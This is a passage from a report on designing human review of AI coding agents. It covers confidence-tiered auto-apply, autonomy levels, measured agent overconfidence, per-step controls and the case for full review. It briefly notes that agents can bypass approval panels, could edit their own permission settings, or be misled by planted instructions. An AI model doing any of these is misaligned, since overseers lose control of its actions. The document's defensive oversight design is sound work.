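| Cautious (the default) | Only high-confidence changes apply automatically |
| Balanced | Clear, routine changes apply automatically, and ambiguous ones wait |
| Full automation | Changes apply automatically unless the agent marks them as uncertain |

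The system covers labels, fields, issue types, assignees and closing an issue, but not pushing code or opening pull requests. GitHub warns that the system is not a security control. An agent with permission to change issues can bypass the panel and apply a change directly.

Most of these changes are easy to reverse, so issues are a sensible place to try the idea. But the setting sorts changes by how likely they are to be wrong, without accounting for how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a reviewer takes ten seconds per change and catches 90% of errors, and that a wrong label wastes one minute while wrongly closing a customer's bug report wastes an hour. With these invented figures, a person should review a label if the chance of error is above about 19% and a closure if it is above about 0.3%, so no single confidence threshold suits both.

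An administrator can partly correct for this. According to GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, the instructions for an automation can tell the agent to suggest certain changes instead of applying them, however confident it is. A team could let the agent label issues freely but have a person confirm every closure. If a wrong closure would be serious, the team should also withhold the permission to close issues, because the agent might not follow the instruction.

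### Tiers in a scientific workflow system

Pegasus AI Studio, a service that lets scientists run coding agents on shared computing clusters, sorts actions by what they do and where they do it. Thareja and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it can work freely in the user's project but needs confirmation for riskier steps. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

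By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because its own settings are stored there and changing them could alter what it is allowed to do. It always needs confirmation before submitting a workflow to the cluster, even if the user has turned off prompts for ordinary commands.

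The cost model supports that last rule. In one of the researchers' case studies, a single workflow started 350 jobs and ran for 54 minutes on shared machines. One approval prompt therefore covers a lot of computing time, and a scientist sees few prompts compared with the number of commands the agent runs. Software can also detect a submission or a file's location without relying on the agent's assessment of its own work.

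Thareja and colleagues have not moved any kind of action to autopilot because they first want evidence that the agent can perform it reliably without human correction. To gather that evidence, the system records each failed workflow, whether a later run succeeded, and whether the user said the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. They had not yet collected any answers for evaluation, and most users so far have been the system's developers and collaborators who already knew the software, so they have not tested whether the prompts are in the right places for other people.

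### An agent's confidence in its own work

GitHub's tiers save time safely only if the agent is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent wrote a fix, another agent using the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

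| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | How often it would rate a correct fix above a faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

A coin toss would score 50% in the last column. The averages could be corrected, for example by treating GPT's 73% as 35%, but that wouldn't improve how well a model ranks the fixes. Since GitHub's three confidence levels are a ranking, poor ranking is the more serious problem for a system like this.

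*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds agents overconfident but describes their scores as useful for ranking. How well an agent ranks its work probably depends on the task, since choosing a label for an issue is usually much easier than judging a change across several files. Newer models may also do better than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested. GitHub's announcement gives no figures on how often high-confidence changes are wrong.

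An agent's confidence that an action will succeed is also different from confidence that the action is authorized. An agent may correctly believe it can merge a pull request but mistakenly assume the developer wants it to. Planted instructions could also mislead an agent into being quite confident in a harmful change.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. Among the fixes that failed, the share it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. A company that skipped human review for fixes rated 70% or higher would still have accepted nearly half of the failed ones.

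An agent's low confidence is a better reason to ask for a review than its high confidence is to skip one. Across all the methods in the experiment, agents rated their confidence below 30% for only 11% of successful fixes, so reviewing everything rated that low would add reviews for few good fixes. A team that skips reviews when confidence is high should have someone check a random sample of those changes. If 100 sampled labels contain no errors, the error rate is probably below about 3%, which may be good enough for labels but not for closures.

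### Controls for the date test

For the failing date test, the model favors a few careful decisions by people and automatic limits on everything else.

| Step | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files on the developer's computer | The task authorization, with earlier versions saved in Git | Mistakes are cheap to undo, and a reviewer will see the final changes |
| Run the tests | An isolated environment without secrets or open internet access | The agent may run them dozens of times, and the command does not show what the script does |
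| Install a package | A list of permitted packages, with an automated approver for anything else | Software can compare names and versions reliably, but installation may run harmful code |
| Push a new branch | A credential limited to that repository, a check of the destination, and a hold on workflows that have secrets | The push is routine if it goes to the right place and starts nothing powerful |
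| Open a pull request | The task authorization and a limit of one | Colleagues expect it and can close it easily |
| Merge the pull request | Approval of the exact version by someone other than the sponsor | The change may reach customers, and one review covers all the agent's work |
| Comment on the library's issue page | The sponsor's approval of the exact text, after a check of the library's rules | Nobody can recall the emails, and the decision may depend on what only the developer knows |
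| Propose a fix to the library | The sponsor reads and approves the patch, after a check of the destination and the library's rules | The code becomes public, and strangers have to spend time on it |

Only the last three steps need a person's decision each time, and most attempts to fix the test will involve only one of them, the merge, so the developer can spend much longer than ten seconds on each decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that one proposed comment in ten is a bad idea and that a developer who reads for a full minute catches 80% of those. Asking for approval then saves time overall if a bad comment would take up more than about 13 minutes in total for everyone involved.

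The 80-person experiment with four interfaces gives a rough idea of when a fuller prompt is worthwhile. With the ledger, people took about 17 seconds longer per action than with the conventional prompt and caught 31 percentage points more of the unsafe actions. If one action in ten is unsafe and people stay as alert as they were in the experiment, the extra time is worthwhile when each missed unsafe action would lose more than about nine minutes.

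### The case for reviewing every action

Some systems may be too important for this approach. If an agent works on a power grid, a hospital's records or a bank's payments, a single bad command can harm many people before anyone reviews the result. Supporters of full review can argue that the company cannot reliably tell beforehand which commands are safe, and that ten seconds is very little time to spend when the possible loss is so large.

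They can also argue that unreviewed mistakes build on one another. An agent that misidentifies a server may base its next twenty actions on that error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that go unreviewed. In its example, a person should review about a fifth of the actions even though the basic harm per action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it. The figures are illustrative, but they show how the simple formula can lead to too little review when actions depend on one another.

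Anthropic's testers also had no real system to protect, so their results don't show how many dangerous changes trained operators would catch. An operator who reviews ten planned changes a day, with a colleague checking each one, might catch far more than 17% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and 65% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

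The weakness of this argument is that important work does not by itself make people careful. In the same survey, developers on safety-critical systems were more likely than others to approve most kinds of action without close review. An operator who has to approve every log file the agent reads may be clicking by habit when the agent proposes to shut something down.

A company that runs critical systems should therefore have a person review every action that changes them, but let the agent read what it needs without approval unless the material is secret. It should also test its reviewers by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that the software will not run. If reviewers miss too many of these, or if the agent proposes more changes than they can read properly, the company should stop letting the agent make changes and have it draft them for an operator to carry out.

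Waiting for review can also cause harm, since it may keep a service offline longer during an outage. For such cases, operators can approve a short list of emergency steps in advance, such as switching to a backup server, after testing that each step works and that they can reverse it. The agent would still have to wait for approval of any other step.
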